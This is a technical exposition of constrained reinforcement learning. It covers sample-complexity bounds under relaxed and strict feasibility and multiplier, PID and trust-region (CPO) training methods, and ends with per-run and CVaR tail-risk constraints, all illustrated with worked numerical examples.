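A cost limit adds a second condition, which can be more or less demanding. Let $V_r^{\pi}$ and $V_c^{\pi}$ be the expected total reward and cost of a policy π in one episode, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy within the limit $b$. Relaxed feasibility requires

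$$V_r^{\pi}\ge V_r^{\pi^*}-\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad V_c^{\pi}\le b+\varepsilon ,$$

while strict feasibility requires

$$V_r^{\pi}\ge V_r^{\pi^*}-\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad V_c^{\pi}\le b .$$

Even the strict version limits only the expected cost, so single runs may still exceed $b$.

The difficulty of the strict version depends on the Slater constant,

$$\zeta = b-\min_{\pi}V_c^{\pi},$$

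which is the gap between the limit and the expected cost of the safest possible policy. If the limit is 5 and the safest policy has an expected cost of 3, then ζ is 2.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) proves that about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough for relaxed feasibility, the same order as without any constraint. For strict feasibility, the paper's algorithm needs about $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes, which is $H^2/\zeta^2$ times as many. With $H = 20$ steps and $\zeta = 2$, this factor is 100, and halving $\zeta$ quadruples it.

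| Standard | Formula | 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 3.2 million |
| Relaxed feasibility | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 3.2 million |
| Strict feasibility, ζ = 2 | $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ | 320 million |
| Strict feasibility, ζ = 1 | $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ | 1.28 billion |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they are useful for comparing the standards but not for planning an experiment.

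The strict bound grows to infinity as ζ approaches zero. When the cost limit is zero, ζ is always zero, because costs are never negative and no policy can go below the limit. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for tasks in which the agent must never cause any harm. Results for those tasks need other assumptions, such as a known minimum for every non-zero transition probability.

### Why cost needs a finer estimate than reward

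*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) explains the extra factor with a choice between two options. In terms of costs, the risky option has reward $H$ and cost $b+\zeta$, while the safe option has reward 0 and cost $b-\zeta$. The best policy that keeps expected cost within the limit $b$ picks each option half the time. With $H=20$, its average reward is 10 and its expected cost is exactly $b$.

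Suppose the learner overestimates the safe option's cost by 0.2 and knows everything else exactly. If ζ is 2, it chooses the safe option 52.6% of the time and earns 9.47 instead of 10, a loss of about 5%. If ζ is 0.2, its estimate of the safe option's cost is exactly $b$, so it never takes the risky option and earns nothing.

In general, when the error $\varepsilon'$ in the cost estimate is small compared with $\zeta$, the learner loses about $H\varepsilon'/(4\zeta)$ in reward. To keep this loss below $\varepsilon$, it has to estimate the cost to within roughly $\varepsilon\zeta/H$. That is finer than $\varepsilon$ by a factor of $H/\zeta$, so it takes $H^2/\zeta^2$ times as much data.

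If the learner instead underestimates the safe option's cost by 0.2 and ζ is 2, it chooses that option only 47.6% of the time, and its expected cost exceeds the limit $b$ by about 0.1. Relaxed feasibility allows this excess if ε is at least 0.1. It also lets the learner raise its limit slightly, so that the best policy passes the test despite estimation errors.

Under strict feasibility, the learner must lower the limit by its remaining uncertainty about the cost. Lowering it by Δ reduces the reward by no more than $H\Delta/\zeta$, because the learner can use the safest policy in a share $\Delta/\zeta$ of episodes and the best policy in the rest. This mixture brings the expected cost at least Δ below the limit and gives up at most $H$ in each episode that uses the safest policy. With $H=20$ and ζ = 2, lowering the limit by 0.05 means using the safest policy in 2.5% of episodes, which loses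 at most 0.5 in reward. If the learner may lose no more than that, its estimate of the cost must be accurate to within 0.05.

A better algorithm cannot avoid this in general. Vaswani and colleagues construct a family of environments in which the agent passes through a tree of choices to one of many states. Every action there keeps the agent in a rewarding state for about the same time, except that in some versions of the environment a single action keeps it there very slightly longer. The difference in reward is far smaller than ε, so a learner without a cost limit could ignore it. Under a strict limit the action also changes which policies are allowed, so the learner has to test every candidate finely enough to detect it. With a discount factor γ, any algorithm that achieves strict feasibility needs, in the worst case, at least a constant times

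$$\frac{SA\,\ln(1/4\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2\,\zeta^2}$$

samples. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the role of the episode length, so a discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to about 20 steps.

This bound holds even for a learner with a simulator that can sample any action in any state. Liu and colleagues point out that it also applies to an agent that must learn from whole episodes. A simulator can imitate an episode, so if such an agent could learn with less data, running it in the simulator would violate the bound. Their algorithm matches the bound up to constants and logarithms, so having to reach states through episodes instead of sampling them directly doesn't raise the order of the data requirement.

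### How the algorithm works

The algorithm of Liu and colleagues repeats these steps in every episode:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting what followed each action. It updates the estimate only when the number of visits to some state-action pair at some step has doubled, so a pair with a million visits triggers only about 20 updates. The proof needs the number of different models to stay small.
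2. It computes a bonus for uncertainty, which it adds to the reward and subtracts from the cost. For a pair with $N$ observations, the bonus is

$$c_1\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{V}\,\log(1/\delta')}{N}}+c_2\,\frac{H\log(1/\delta')}{N},$$

 where $\mathbb{V}$ is the estimated variance of what follows, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants, and $\delta'$ is a very small probability derived from δ.

3. It shifts the limit to $b+\varepsilon/2$ for relaxed feasibility or $b-\zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$ for strict feasibility. With 20 steps, ζ = 2 and ε = 1, a limit of 5 becomes 5.5 or 4.95.
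4. It alternates between two updates. For a fixed multiplier λ, it finds the best policy for the reward minus λ times the cost, which is an ordinary backward pass. It then raises λ if that policy's estimated cost is above the shifted limit and lowers λ if it is below.
5. It runs a random mixture of the policies from step 4 for one episode and records the result.

After the last episode, the algorithm returns a mixture of all the policies it has run. The agent uses this mixture by picking one policy at random and following it for a whole episode.

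Sample complexity measures only data, but the algorithm also needs a lot of computation. In the example above, the strict version needs on the order of 4 million rounds of step 4 before every episode, while the relaxed version needs 160,000, again ignoring constant factors.

The algorithm does not know the transition probabilities, but it relies on other assumptions. It knows the reward and cost of every action in every state, although Liu and colleagues say the results extend easily to unknown rewards and costs. It also receives ζ as an input, and if that value is too high, it runs too few episodes. Vaswani and colleagues show that a learner with a simulator can estimate ζ to within a factor of 2, and that this takes far fewer samples than the main task when ε is small compared with the episode length. Finally, the agent returns to the same starting state after every episode, so it cannot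 stay trapped for longer than one episode.

### A safe result can come from unsafe training

Strict feasibility applies only to the policy that the learner returns. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) defines safe exploration as also requiring every intermediate policy to be safe.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm explores by subtracting the bonus from the cost, which can make an unfamiliar action seem less harmful than it is. With the constants from their proof, δ at 5% and 3.2 million episodes, the second term of the bonus alone exceeds 20 until the agent has tried an action about 3,000 times in a given state and step. A 20-step episode can cost at most 20, so until then the algorithm treats the action as having no immediate or later cost. A practical version would use smaller constants, but it would still explore by underestimating cost.

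Their measure of violation also lets good episodes offset bad ones. It adds up $V_c^{\pi}-b$ over all episodes, counting a policy below the limit as negative, and replaces the sum by zero if it is negative. Under strict feasibility, the bound on this total over $K$ episodes is roughly

$$\sqrt{SAH^3K}-K\Delta ,$$

where Δ is the reduction in the limit, leaving out the error from the alternating updates. The first term dominates early on. After a million episodes in the example, the theorem still allows an average excess of about 1.7 over a limit of 5. The returned mixture satisfies the limit because the second term eventually catches up, which means that later episodes below the limit compensate for earlier ones above it. This makes sense for a budget but not for accidents, so Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, count only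 the excesses.

To keep every episode within the limit, the agent needs a known policy whose expected cost is below the limit. Stradi and colleagues' algorithm also needs to know that expected cost. In each episode, it randomly chooses between the known policy and an exploratory one. It sets the probabilities so that the expected cost stays within the limit even if the exploratory policy has the highest plausible cost. Suppose that an episode has 20 steps, each with a cost of at most 1, the limit is 5 and the known policy's expected cost is 3. At the start, the exploratory policy's cost could be as high as 20, so the agent runs the known policy with probability 15/17, or about 88%. The expected cost is then at most 15/17 × 3 + 2/17 × 20 = 5. As the agent learns more about the costs, it can explore more often.

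This satisfies the definition of zero violation, but only because the expected cost is averaged over the random choice between the two policies. In 12% of cases, the agent spends a whole episode running a policy whose cost could be four times the limit.

In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) obtain both guarantees at once for tasks with several rewards to balance. With high probability, every policy their algorithm runs or returns satisfies the limit, and the returned policy's shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes. The algorithm uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost. It too starts from a known safe policy, whose cost is also known and is below the limit by some margin. If only that cost is unknown, the learner can run the policy to estimate it cautiously, still without violations.

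If a safe policy with a margin exists but the learner does not know it, both groups can guarantee only that the total violation stays below a constant, however long training lasts. Stradi and colleagues first search for such a policy by minimising violations. Their bound on the length of this search grows as $1/\zeta^4$, so halving the margin $\zeta$ multiplies the bound by 16.

Staying safe during learning also reduces the reward a learner collects. Stradi and colleagues prove that an algorithm whose total violation grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$ has regret of at least about $\sqrt{T}/\zeta$ in some environments. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) adds a second unavoidable term, $1/(m\zeta)$, for a learner that must stay safe throughout, where $m$ is the margin of its starting policy. If that policy is only just safe, the learner has little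 room to try others, even if much safer ones exist. This term doesn't grow with $T$, so it matters most in short training runs.

### Several limits, and tasks that never end

A self-driving car may have separate limits for collisions, energy and passenger discomfort. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, extend the algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues to this case, assuming access to a simulator. Their bound on the data needed grows in proportion to the number of constraints under relaxed feasibility and to the cube of that number under strict feasibility. For the same Slater constant, three constraints multiply the relaxed bound by 3 and the strict one by 27. The cube may come from the method of proof, because an earlier strict bound they cite, by Bai and colleagues, grows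 only in proportion to the number of constraints, though it grows faster with the length of the task. Neither result shows the minimum data needed with several constraints.

Some tasks have no natural end, such as running a sensor network within a limit on average power. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, study the average reward and cost per step over an unlimited run. In place of the episode length, their bounds use two other quantities. The bias span, written $h$ here, measures how much total reward or cost can depend on where the agent starts, after subtracting the long-run average. The transient time $B$ limits how long the agent takes, on average, to settle into the states it will keep visiting. The sample complexities are about

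$$\frac{SA(B+h)}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{(relaxed)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{SA(B+h)}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{(strict)}.$$

The ratio is now $1/\zeta^2$, the same as for episodes. A margin of 2 over 20 steps is 0.1 per step, and $1/0.1^2$ is again 100. Wei and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that strict feasibility requires this factor. The part of the lower bound that depends on $B$ applies only to learners that sample every action in every state equally often. Their upper bounds assume a simulator, known limits on $h$ and $B$, and a condition on how much outcomes vary.

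Returning a mixture of policies is more troubling in this setting because the agent draws one policy at the start and follows it forever. If that policy exceeds the limit, the agent will violate the constraint for as long as it runs. The guarantee covers only the average over many draws.

### What changes in large environments

All these bounds grow in proportion to the number of states. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has about $10^{30}$ possible values, so a bound that counts each image as a separate state is useless for a robot with a camera. The bounds treat every state as unrelated to the others, so an agent that can exploit similarities between states may need far less data.

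In a linear CMDP, $d$ numbers describe each action in each state, and the rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear functions of them. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) extends the analysis of relaxed and strict feasibility to this setting, with the same Slater constant. In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) go further with an algorithm that keeps the expected cost within the limit in every training episode. It again starts from a known safe policy, which it uses only while its estimate of that policy's cost is still uncertain. They prove that, in the simplified one-step version, the number of such uses grows only logarithmically with the length of training.

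Over $K$ episodes, their algorithm's regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{d^5H^8K}$ divided by the safe policy's margin. For a finite environment, they cite a bound of $\sqrt{S^2AH^5K}$ divided by the same margin. With 10 descriptive numbers ($d$), 20 steps ($H$) and 4 actions ($A$), the linear bound is smaller only if there are more than about 14,000 states ($S$). Neither the linear bound nor the computing time depends on the number of states.

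The algorithm in *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) learns the $d$ numbers from experience, so nobody has to supply them, and its bound also covers continuous states. But its regret and total violation grow as $K^{3/4}$ instead of $\sqrt{K}$, so halving the average violation takes 16 times as many episodes instead of 4. The algorithm also performs $2H+1$ runs in each round, and the violation bound counts only one of them. With $H = 20$ steps, the other 40 runs are for learning the representation. Leaving any harm they do out of the total is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real road.

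The lower bounds carry over to large environments more easily than the algorithms do. Any class of environments that includes the hard finite ones is at least as hard in the worst case, so the data needed by a method that covers the whole class still grows with the factor $1/\zeta^2$, though a particular large environment may be much easier. The upper bounds hold only where their assumptions do, and a designer who trains a neural network on camera images usually knows neither ζ nor whether a linear description fits. The formulas are still a reason to expect that a tighter limit will require more data, but the designer cannot use them to decide when to stop training.

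## How neural-network policies are trained under constraints

A robot with a camera can encounter too many states to list an action for each one in a table, so designers usually represent its policy as a neural network. The network uses a long list of numbers, written θ, to turn the current observation into a probability for each action. Training changes θ in small steps that make rewarding actions more likely. Training must also enforce any cost limit through these small steps, usually by turning the cost into a penalty and adjusting the penalty's weight along the way.

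### The multiplier method

The multiplier method replaces the constrained problem with a single objective,

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=V_r^{\pi}-\lambda\,(V_c^{\pi}-b),$$

where the multiplier λ is never negative. A policy loses λ for every unit by which its expected cost exceeds the limit $b$, and gains λ for every unit below it. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and records the rewards and costs.
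2. It changes θ slightly in the direction $\nabla_\theta V_r-\lambda\nabla_\theta V_c$, which increases the objective for the current λ.
3. It changes the multiplier to $\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(V_c-b)\big)$, where η is a step size.

The multiplier λ therefore rises while the measured cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint.

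In the second step, the agent works out how much each action contributed to later rewards. Most algorithms do this by training another network, called a critic, to estimate future reward. A constrained agent also needs to estimate future cost. A single critic for the combined signal would go out of date whenever λ changed, so Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, train separate critics for reward and cost. They also divide the policy step by $1+\lambda$, because otherwise a multiplier of 99 could make the step about 100 times as large and destabilise training.

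Suppose an agent can learn policy A, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 40, or policy B, with a reward of 4 and a cost of 10. The cost limit is 25. Choosing A or B with equal probability gives an expected cost of 25 and an expected reward of 7, the highest possible within the limit. The objective is $10-15\lambda$ for A and $4+15\lambda$ for B, so both equal 7 at $\lambda = 0.2$. Training favours A when $\lambda$ is below 0.2 and B when it is above 0.2.

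If λ starts at 0, η is 0.01 and the learner always finds the better policy at once, λ takes the values 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.15, 0.30 and so on, and the learner uses policies A, A, B, A, B and so on. Its average cost approaches 25, but it never uses a policy with a cost of 25. If training stops while it is using A, the designer gets a policy whose expected cost is 60% above the limit.

A smaller step size doesn't solve this. With η at 0.001, the learner chooses A for the first 14 rounds instead of the first two, then still switches between A and B as λ alternates between 0.195 and 0.21. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that λ acts as a memory of past violations because, unless it has hit zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the total excess so far. Raising λ from 0 to 0.2 with a step size of 0.001 therefore requires a total excess cost of 200.

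### Why the right multiplier does not give the right policy

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove that, for expected costs, some choice of λ makes the highest value of the penalized objective equal to the best reward within the limit. Let $d(\lambda)$ be the highest value of that objective that any policy can reach for a given λ. This is never less than the best reward within the limit, because a policy within the limit keeps its whole reward and may gain a bonus for staying below it. In the example, $d$ is 10 at λ = 0, 8.5 at 0.1, 7 at 0.2 and 8.5 again at 0.3. Its lowest value, 7, equals the reward of the best mixture, so the difference between the two, called the duality gap, is zero.

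Paternain and colleagues show that the gap is always zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit (a positive Slater constant). The proof uses the frequencies with which a policy visits each state and takes each action there. For any two policies, there is a third whose frequencies are a weighted average of theirs. If the best reward is plotted against the limit, the curve therefore never falls below a straight line joining two of its points. In the example, the best reward rises from 4 at a limit of 10 to 10 at a limit of 40. The slope is 0.2, the same as the ideal multiplier, so the multiplier is also the extra reward gained by raising the limit by one unit. If the agent could not mix A and B, its best reward at a limit of 25 would be 4 instead of 7, and the gap would be 3.

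A neural network can represent only some policies, which may open a small gap. Suppose that it can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total difference of ε in every state, that rewards and costs are at most 1 per step, and that γ is the discount factor. The gap is then at most $(1+\lambda)\,\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where λ comes from a slightly stricter version of the problem. If λ is 0.2, ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the bound is 1.2, on a scale where total reward can reach 100. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that common networks cannot match every policy this closely, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the spread, of a bell curve. A robot with such a policy cannot divide its actions evenly between steering left and steering right around an obstacle.

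The theorem guarantees that the two values are equal, but it does not identify a policy. At λ = 0.2, A, B and every mixture of them score 7, including mixtures that exceed the limit. Similarly, the convergence result in the same paper shows that $d(\lambda)$ approaches the best constrained reward, but not that the latest policy's reward does.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain why such ties are common. The penalised problem, like any problem without constraints, always has a best policy that never randomises, but a constrained problem often needs a policy that does. When it does, the two policies must score equally at the ideal λ, so the penalised score does not favour the one that satisfies the constraint.

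The agent can avoid this problem by drawing one of the policies from the whole of training at random for each episode. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) calls this a mixed policy. In the example, it satisfies the expected-cost constraint, although half the episodes use the policy with a cost of 40. With neural networks, a designer would have to store every version from training. Averaging the parameters θ instead does not work, because a network with the average parameters does not generally behave like the average of the networks.

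### Delay, and PID control of the multiplier

Even without a tie, the cost can swing above and below the limit because λ responds late. While the cost is above the limit, λ keeps rising, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The large penalty then pushes the cost well below. By the time λ has fallen far enough for reward to matter again, it is too low to stop the cost from rising past the limit. Stooke and colleagues show that the equations for λ and the cost have the same form as those for a weight on a spring, which oscillates around its resting point unless something damps it.

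The policy network adds a further delay because it has to relearn its behaviour when λ changes. In a test by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, after about 382,000 short runs λ passed the value at which the policy should have switched, but the policy switched only after about 390,000. Stooke and colleagues note that the usual convergence proofs require λ to change more slowly than the policy, so training may go through many policies that violate the constraints before the penalty takes full effect.

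They treat λ as the setting of a controller, like the power of a heater under a thermostat. The ordinary update uses only the accumulated excess. A PID controller, the standard type in engineering, adds a proportional term for the current excess and a derivative term for how fast the cost is rising:

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess $V_c-b$, $I$ is the accumulated excess, and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the weights $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$. Suppose these are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.1, and the limit $b$ is 25. If the cost has just risen from 28 to 31 and the accumulated excess is 40, then λ is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1. If the cost next falls to 26, λ drops to 0.05 + 0.41 = 0.46. The ordinary update would have raised λ from 0.40 to 0.41, even though the cost was falling.

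On four simulated robot tasks, the proportional term reduced total violations for most settings of $K_I$. In a further test, the derivative term stopped the cost from overshooting the limit. A large $K_I$ alone also removed the swings, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Multiplying all rewards by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the ideal λ ten times as large, so a controller tuned for one scale fails on another. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescaled the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, which made training almost identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

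Later results are less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and the ordinary update, even after considerable tuning. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), lowering $K_D$ from 1 to 0.001 on one task raised the violation rate from about 51% to almost 100%. *LOCU* (2026) found that, with several constraints, only a narrow range of settings kept the costs fairly steady at their limits. PID control can damp the swings, but it needs the right settings, and each failed attempt to find them on a real machine may cause harm.

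### Making the last policy settle

Damping the multiplier does not break a tie between policies. One way to break it is to add a small bonus for randomness to the objective, with weight τ. In the example, the learner then chooses A with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(6-30\lambda)/\tau}} .$$

With τ = 1, this is 57% at λ = 0.19, 50% at 0.20 and 43% at 0.21. The expected cost falls smoothly from 27.2 to 25 to 22.8 instead of jumping from 40 to 10, so λ can settle at 0.2, where the latest policy is the right mixture.

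*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) combines this bonus with a small penalty on the square of λ, and in its tests the swings died out. A second method in the paper, which uses the latest gradient as a prediction of the next one, had almost no swings. The last policy of a standard multiplier method violated the constraint. These tests measured the distance to the best policy state by state, which is possible in a small environment but not for a network that processes camera images.

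The extra terms also shift the solution. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) calculates that if the penalty on λ has weight μ, the regularised solution violates an active constraint by exactly μλ. In the example, a weight of 1 would leave the expected cost about 0.2 above the limit. A designer can compensate by lowering the limit, but has to estimate the final λ to know by how much.

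A bonus for randomness makes the policy respond smoothly to the multiplier λ, but λ can still jump when the policy changes. For a fixed policy, the objective is linear in λ, so the exact worst-case λ is either zero or the largest permitted value. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) make λ respond smoothly too, but their method requires a short numerical search at each update.

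An older remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, breaks the tie without moving the solution. It replaces the penalty $\lambda(V_c-b)$ with

$$\frac{\big[\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\rho\,(V_c-b)\big)\big]^2-\lambda^2}{2\rho},$$

where ρ sets the strength of the extra curvature. With λ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.01, A and B now score 5.875 each while the equal mixture still scores 7. The gradient is the ordinary one with $\lambda+\rho(V_c-b)$ in place of λ, so the method resembles proportional control. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, apply the formula to the estimated cost of individual actions. They use a diffusion model as the policy, which builds an action by gradually removing noise and can therefore represent several separate good choices, such as left and right.

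Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead let the switching continue after training. They add λ to the state, so that the network learns a good policy for every value of λ, and keep updating λ while the agent works. The network no longer has to relearn when λ changes, which makes temporary violations smaller. They prove that the long-run average then satisfies the constraint with probability 1, provided that some policy satisfies it with a margin and that the measured averages are unbiased. In a test where an agent had to spend a set share of its time in each of four regions, all 100 runs met every requirement. A guarantee on the long-run average suits a patrol robot, which can make up for a missed visit later, but it is not enough where a single violation can't be undone, as in a car crash.

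### Limiting the cost of each update

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, which tries to keep every policy within the cost limit during training. Before each update, CPO uses only data from the current policy to predict how the change will affect the cost. According to *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), such predictions of reward and cost match the true values and gradients at the current policy. They become less reliable for policies further away, so CPO restricts each update to a trust region, a set of policies close to the current one.

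The size of this region is δ, which here is a distance between policies, not a probability of failure. The distance is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With δ at 0.01, an update can change the probability of any set of actions by at most about 7 percentage points, averaged over the states the agent visits.

For a large network, even this restricted problem is too expensive to solve exactly. CPO therefore replaces the reward and the cost with straight-line approximations. If $g_r$ and $g_c$ are the reward and cost gradients and $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the parameters, it solves

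$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\ g_r^{\top}\Delta\theta\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c-b+g_c^{\top}\Delta\theta\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}H\,\Delta\theta\le\delta .$$

The matrix $H$ describes how much each parameter change affects the action probabilities. CPO calculates its multipliers from scratch for every update, so λ does not have to build up first. It then shortens the step if the sampled data indicate that the result would break a constraint.

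Suppose that θ is a single number, $H$ is 1 and δ is 0.01. No update can then change θ by more than $\sqrt{0.02}$, or about 0.14. If the cost rises by 20 per unit of θ, one update can change it by at most 2.8. With a limit of 25 and a current cost of 24, CPO may increase θ by at most 0.05. With a current cost of 30, no permitted step reaches the limit. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a recovery step, which reduces the cost as far as the trust region allows:

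$$\Delta\theta=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g_c^{\top}H^{-1}g_c}}\;H^{-1}g_c .$$

This lowers the cost to about 27.2, and the next update can bring it back to the limit.

### What the CPO guarantee allows

Achiam and colleagues prove that after an exact trust-region update, the expected discounted cost is at most

$$b+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$\varepsilon_C$ is the largest expected change in future cost, in any state, from choosing one action with the new policy and then returning to the old one. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and $\varepsilon_C$ = 0.1, the theorem allows an excess of about 140. If each step has a cost of at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the theorem does not rule out any policy. Reducing the permitted excess to 1 would require a δ of about 0.0000005, which would make training extremely slow.

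The bound is loose because the prediction assumes the agent will keep visiting the same states. A slight change in its actions can lead it to different states, and the effect can accumulate over the rest of the run. The factor $(1-\gamma)^2$ accounts for this and makes the permitted excess about 110 times as large at γ = 0.99 as at 0.9. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would keep every policy within the limit if the first one was, but they found its steps would be too small to use.

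In practice, CPO does much better than its bound. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone and to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the constrained cost close to the limit, while a multiplier method often corrected too much or too little. Under the multiplier method, a four-legged robot learned to run after about 350 updates, and its cost rose sharply before λ had increased enough to control it. Fixed penalties were very sensitive to their weight. The same robot incurred huge costs at a weight of 1 and earned no reward at 5. However, Stooke and colleagues cite a later comparison in which simple multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better, so CPO's theoretical advantage does not reliably make it safer.

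### Where the guarantees are lost

The theory assumes access to the exact expected cost of a policy, but in practice the agent estimates it from a sample of episodes. Suppose episode costs have a standard deviation of 30 and the agent runs a batch of 30 episodes per update. The average cost then has a standard error of about 5.5, so a policy with a true expected cost of 30 will appear to satisfy a limit of 25 in about 18% of batches. After each such batch, the multiplier method lowers λ, and CPO allows the cost to rise.

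Sampling is much less reliable when costs are rare. If an accident costs 1,000 and happens in 4% of episodes, the expected cost is 40. But 29% of batches of 30 episodes contain no accident, so their measured cost is zero. In those batches, CPO measures a cost 25 below the limit and may have no cost gradient to steer the policy away from accidents. A batch with one accident has an average cost of 33, which exceeds the limit and raises λ. The multiplier method therefore does learn to penalise accidents, but only after the policy has caused some.

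Achiam and colleagues reduce this problem by training a model to estimate the probability that the robot will soon enter an unsafe state. CPO then constrains the sum of this estimate and the actual cost. In their tests, this stricter constraint almost completely offset CPO's approximation errors. The model needs examples of unsafe states to learn from, so the method reduces violations during training but can't prevent the first ones.

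The critics are another source of error. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) point out in *SGPC* that a systematic error in the cost critic shifts the effective limit. A critic that estimates every cost 5 units too low turns a limit of 25 into one of 30. They correct the critic by comparing its average estimate with the average cost of recent episodes. They call this a heuristic because the two averages cover different states and amounts of remaining time. They also warn that a reward critic trained mostly on unsafe behaviour may be unreliable once the policy becomes safe, so it can lead the agent back to unsafe behaviour. Cheng and colleagues find such errors most harmful early in training and in methods that reuse data from old policies.

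### Constraining single runs and rare disasters

Even a perfect solution to all these problems would control only the average cost. To limit the cost of each run, the agent has to track its running total, as it does when planning under an anytime constraint. *Saute RL* applies this idea to neural-network policies. It adds the remaining cost allowance to the state and replaces the reward with a penalty once the allowance is gone.

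In a simulated driving task, the cost at the 99th percentile of episodes during training was 0 with *Saute RL*, compared with 73 for CPO and 83 for PID control. Its average cost was 0.22. Since at most 1% of episodes had any cost, those episodes must have averaged at least 22. The method is designed for safety with probability 1, but a trained network only approximates the policy that would achieve it.

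Tail-risk constraints limit the worst outcomes instead of tracking an allowance. The most common measure is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average cost of the worst share β of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(C)=\min_t\Big\{t+\tfrac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-t)\big]\Big\}.$$

A policy that has an accident with a cost of 1,000 in 1% of runs and no cost otherwise has an expected cost of 10, so it meets an expected-cost limit of 25. Its CVaR for the worst 5% of runs, which is the average cost over those runs, is 200 because they include the 1% with accidents and another 4% without. The policy therefore fails a CVaR limit of 25. CVaR also increases if the accidents become more severe, whereas a chance constraint limits only how often the cost exceeds a threshold.

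Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, show how to combine such constraints with ordinary training methods. Fixing the threshold $t$ in the formula turns the problem into a normal constrained problem with modified rewards and costs, so the zero-gap result applies. Their algorithm adjusts $t$ and λ while a standard method trains the policy. The penalised problem is equivalent to the original if, for every threshold near the best one, some policy satisfies the constraints with a margin.

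The method gets this equivalence by measuring risk over single steps instead of whole runs. For example, in runs of 100 steps, one policy might incur a cost of 1 at a single step in every run, while another incurs a cost of 1 at every step in 1% of runs and nothing in the rest. Without discounting, 1% of all steps have a cost under both policies, so both have a per-step CVaR of 0.2 for the worst 5%. Measured per run, the CVaR is 1 for the first policy and 20 for the second. The method can therefore limit rare severe steps, but it does not distinguish moderate harms spread evenly across runs from those concentrated in a few disastrous ones.

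The tail of the cost distribution over whole runs is hard to measure because there is so little data on it. In a batch of 30 episodes, the worst 1% is less than one episode. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the policy keeps changing during training, so older episodes soon become unrepresentative. It compares the whole distribution of costs with a safe reference distribution that the designer specifies, instead of estimating the tail directly. The reference sets the share of episodes that should have no cost, the share that may exceed the limit, and the pattern of costs in between.

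The method calculates an upper bound on the tail risk from the difference between the two distributions. While the bound is acceptable, training increases the reward. When it is too high, training ignores the reward and only reduces the cost, much like CPO's recovery step. The paper proves that updates within a suitable trust region keep the risk within its budget with high probability. In its tests on continuous control tasks, violations during training were rarer and less severe than with the other methods tested.

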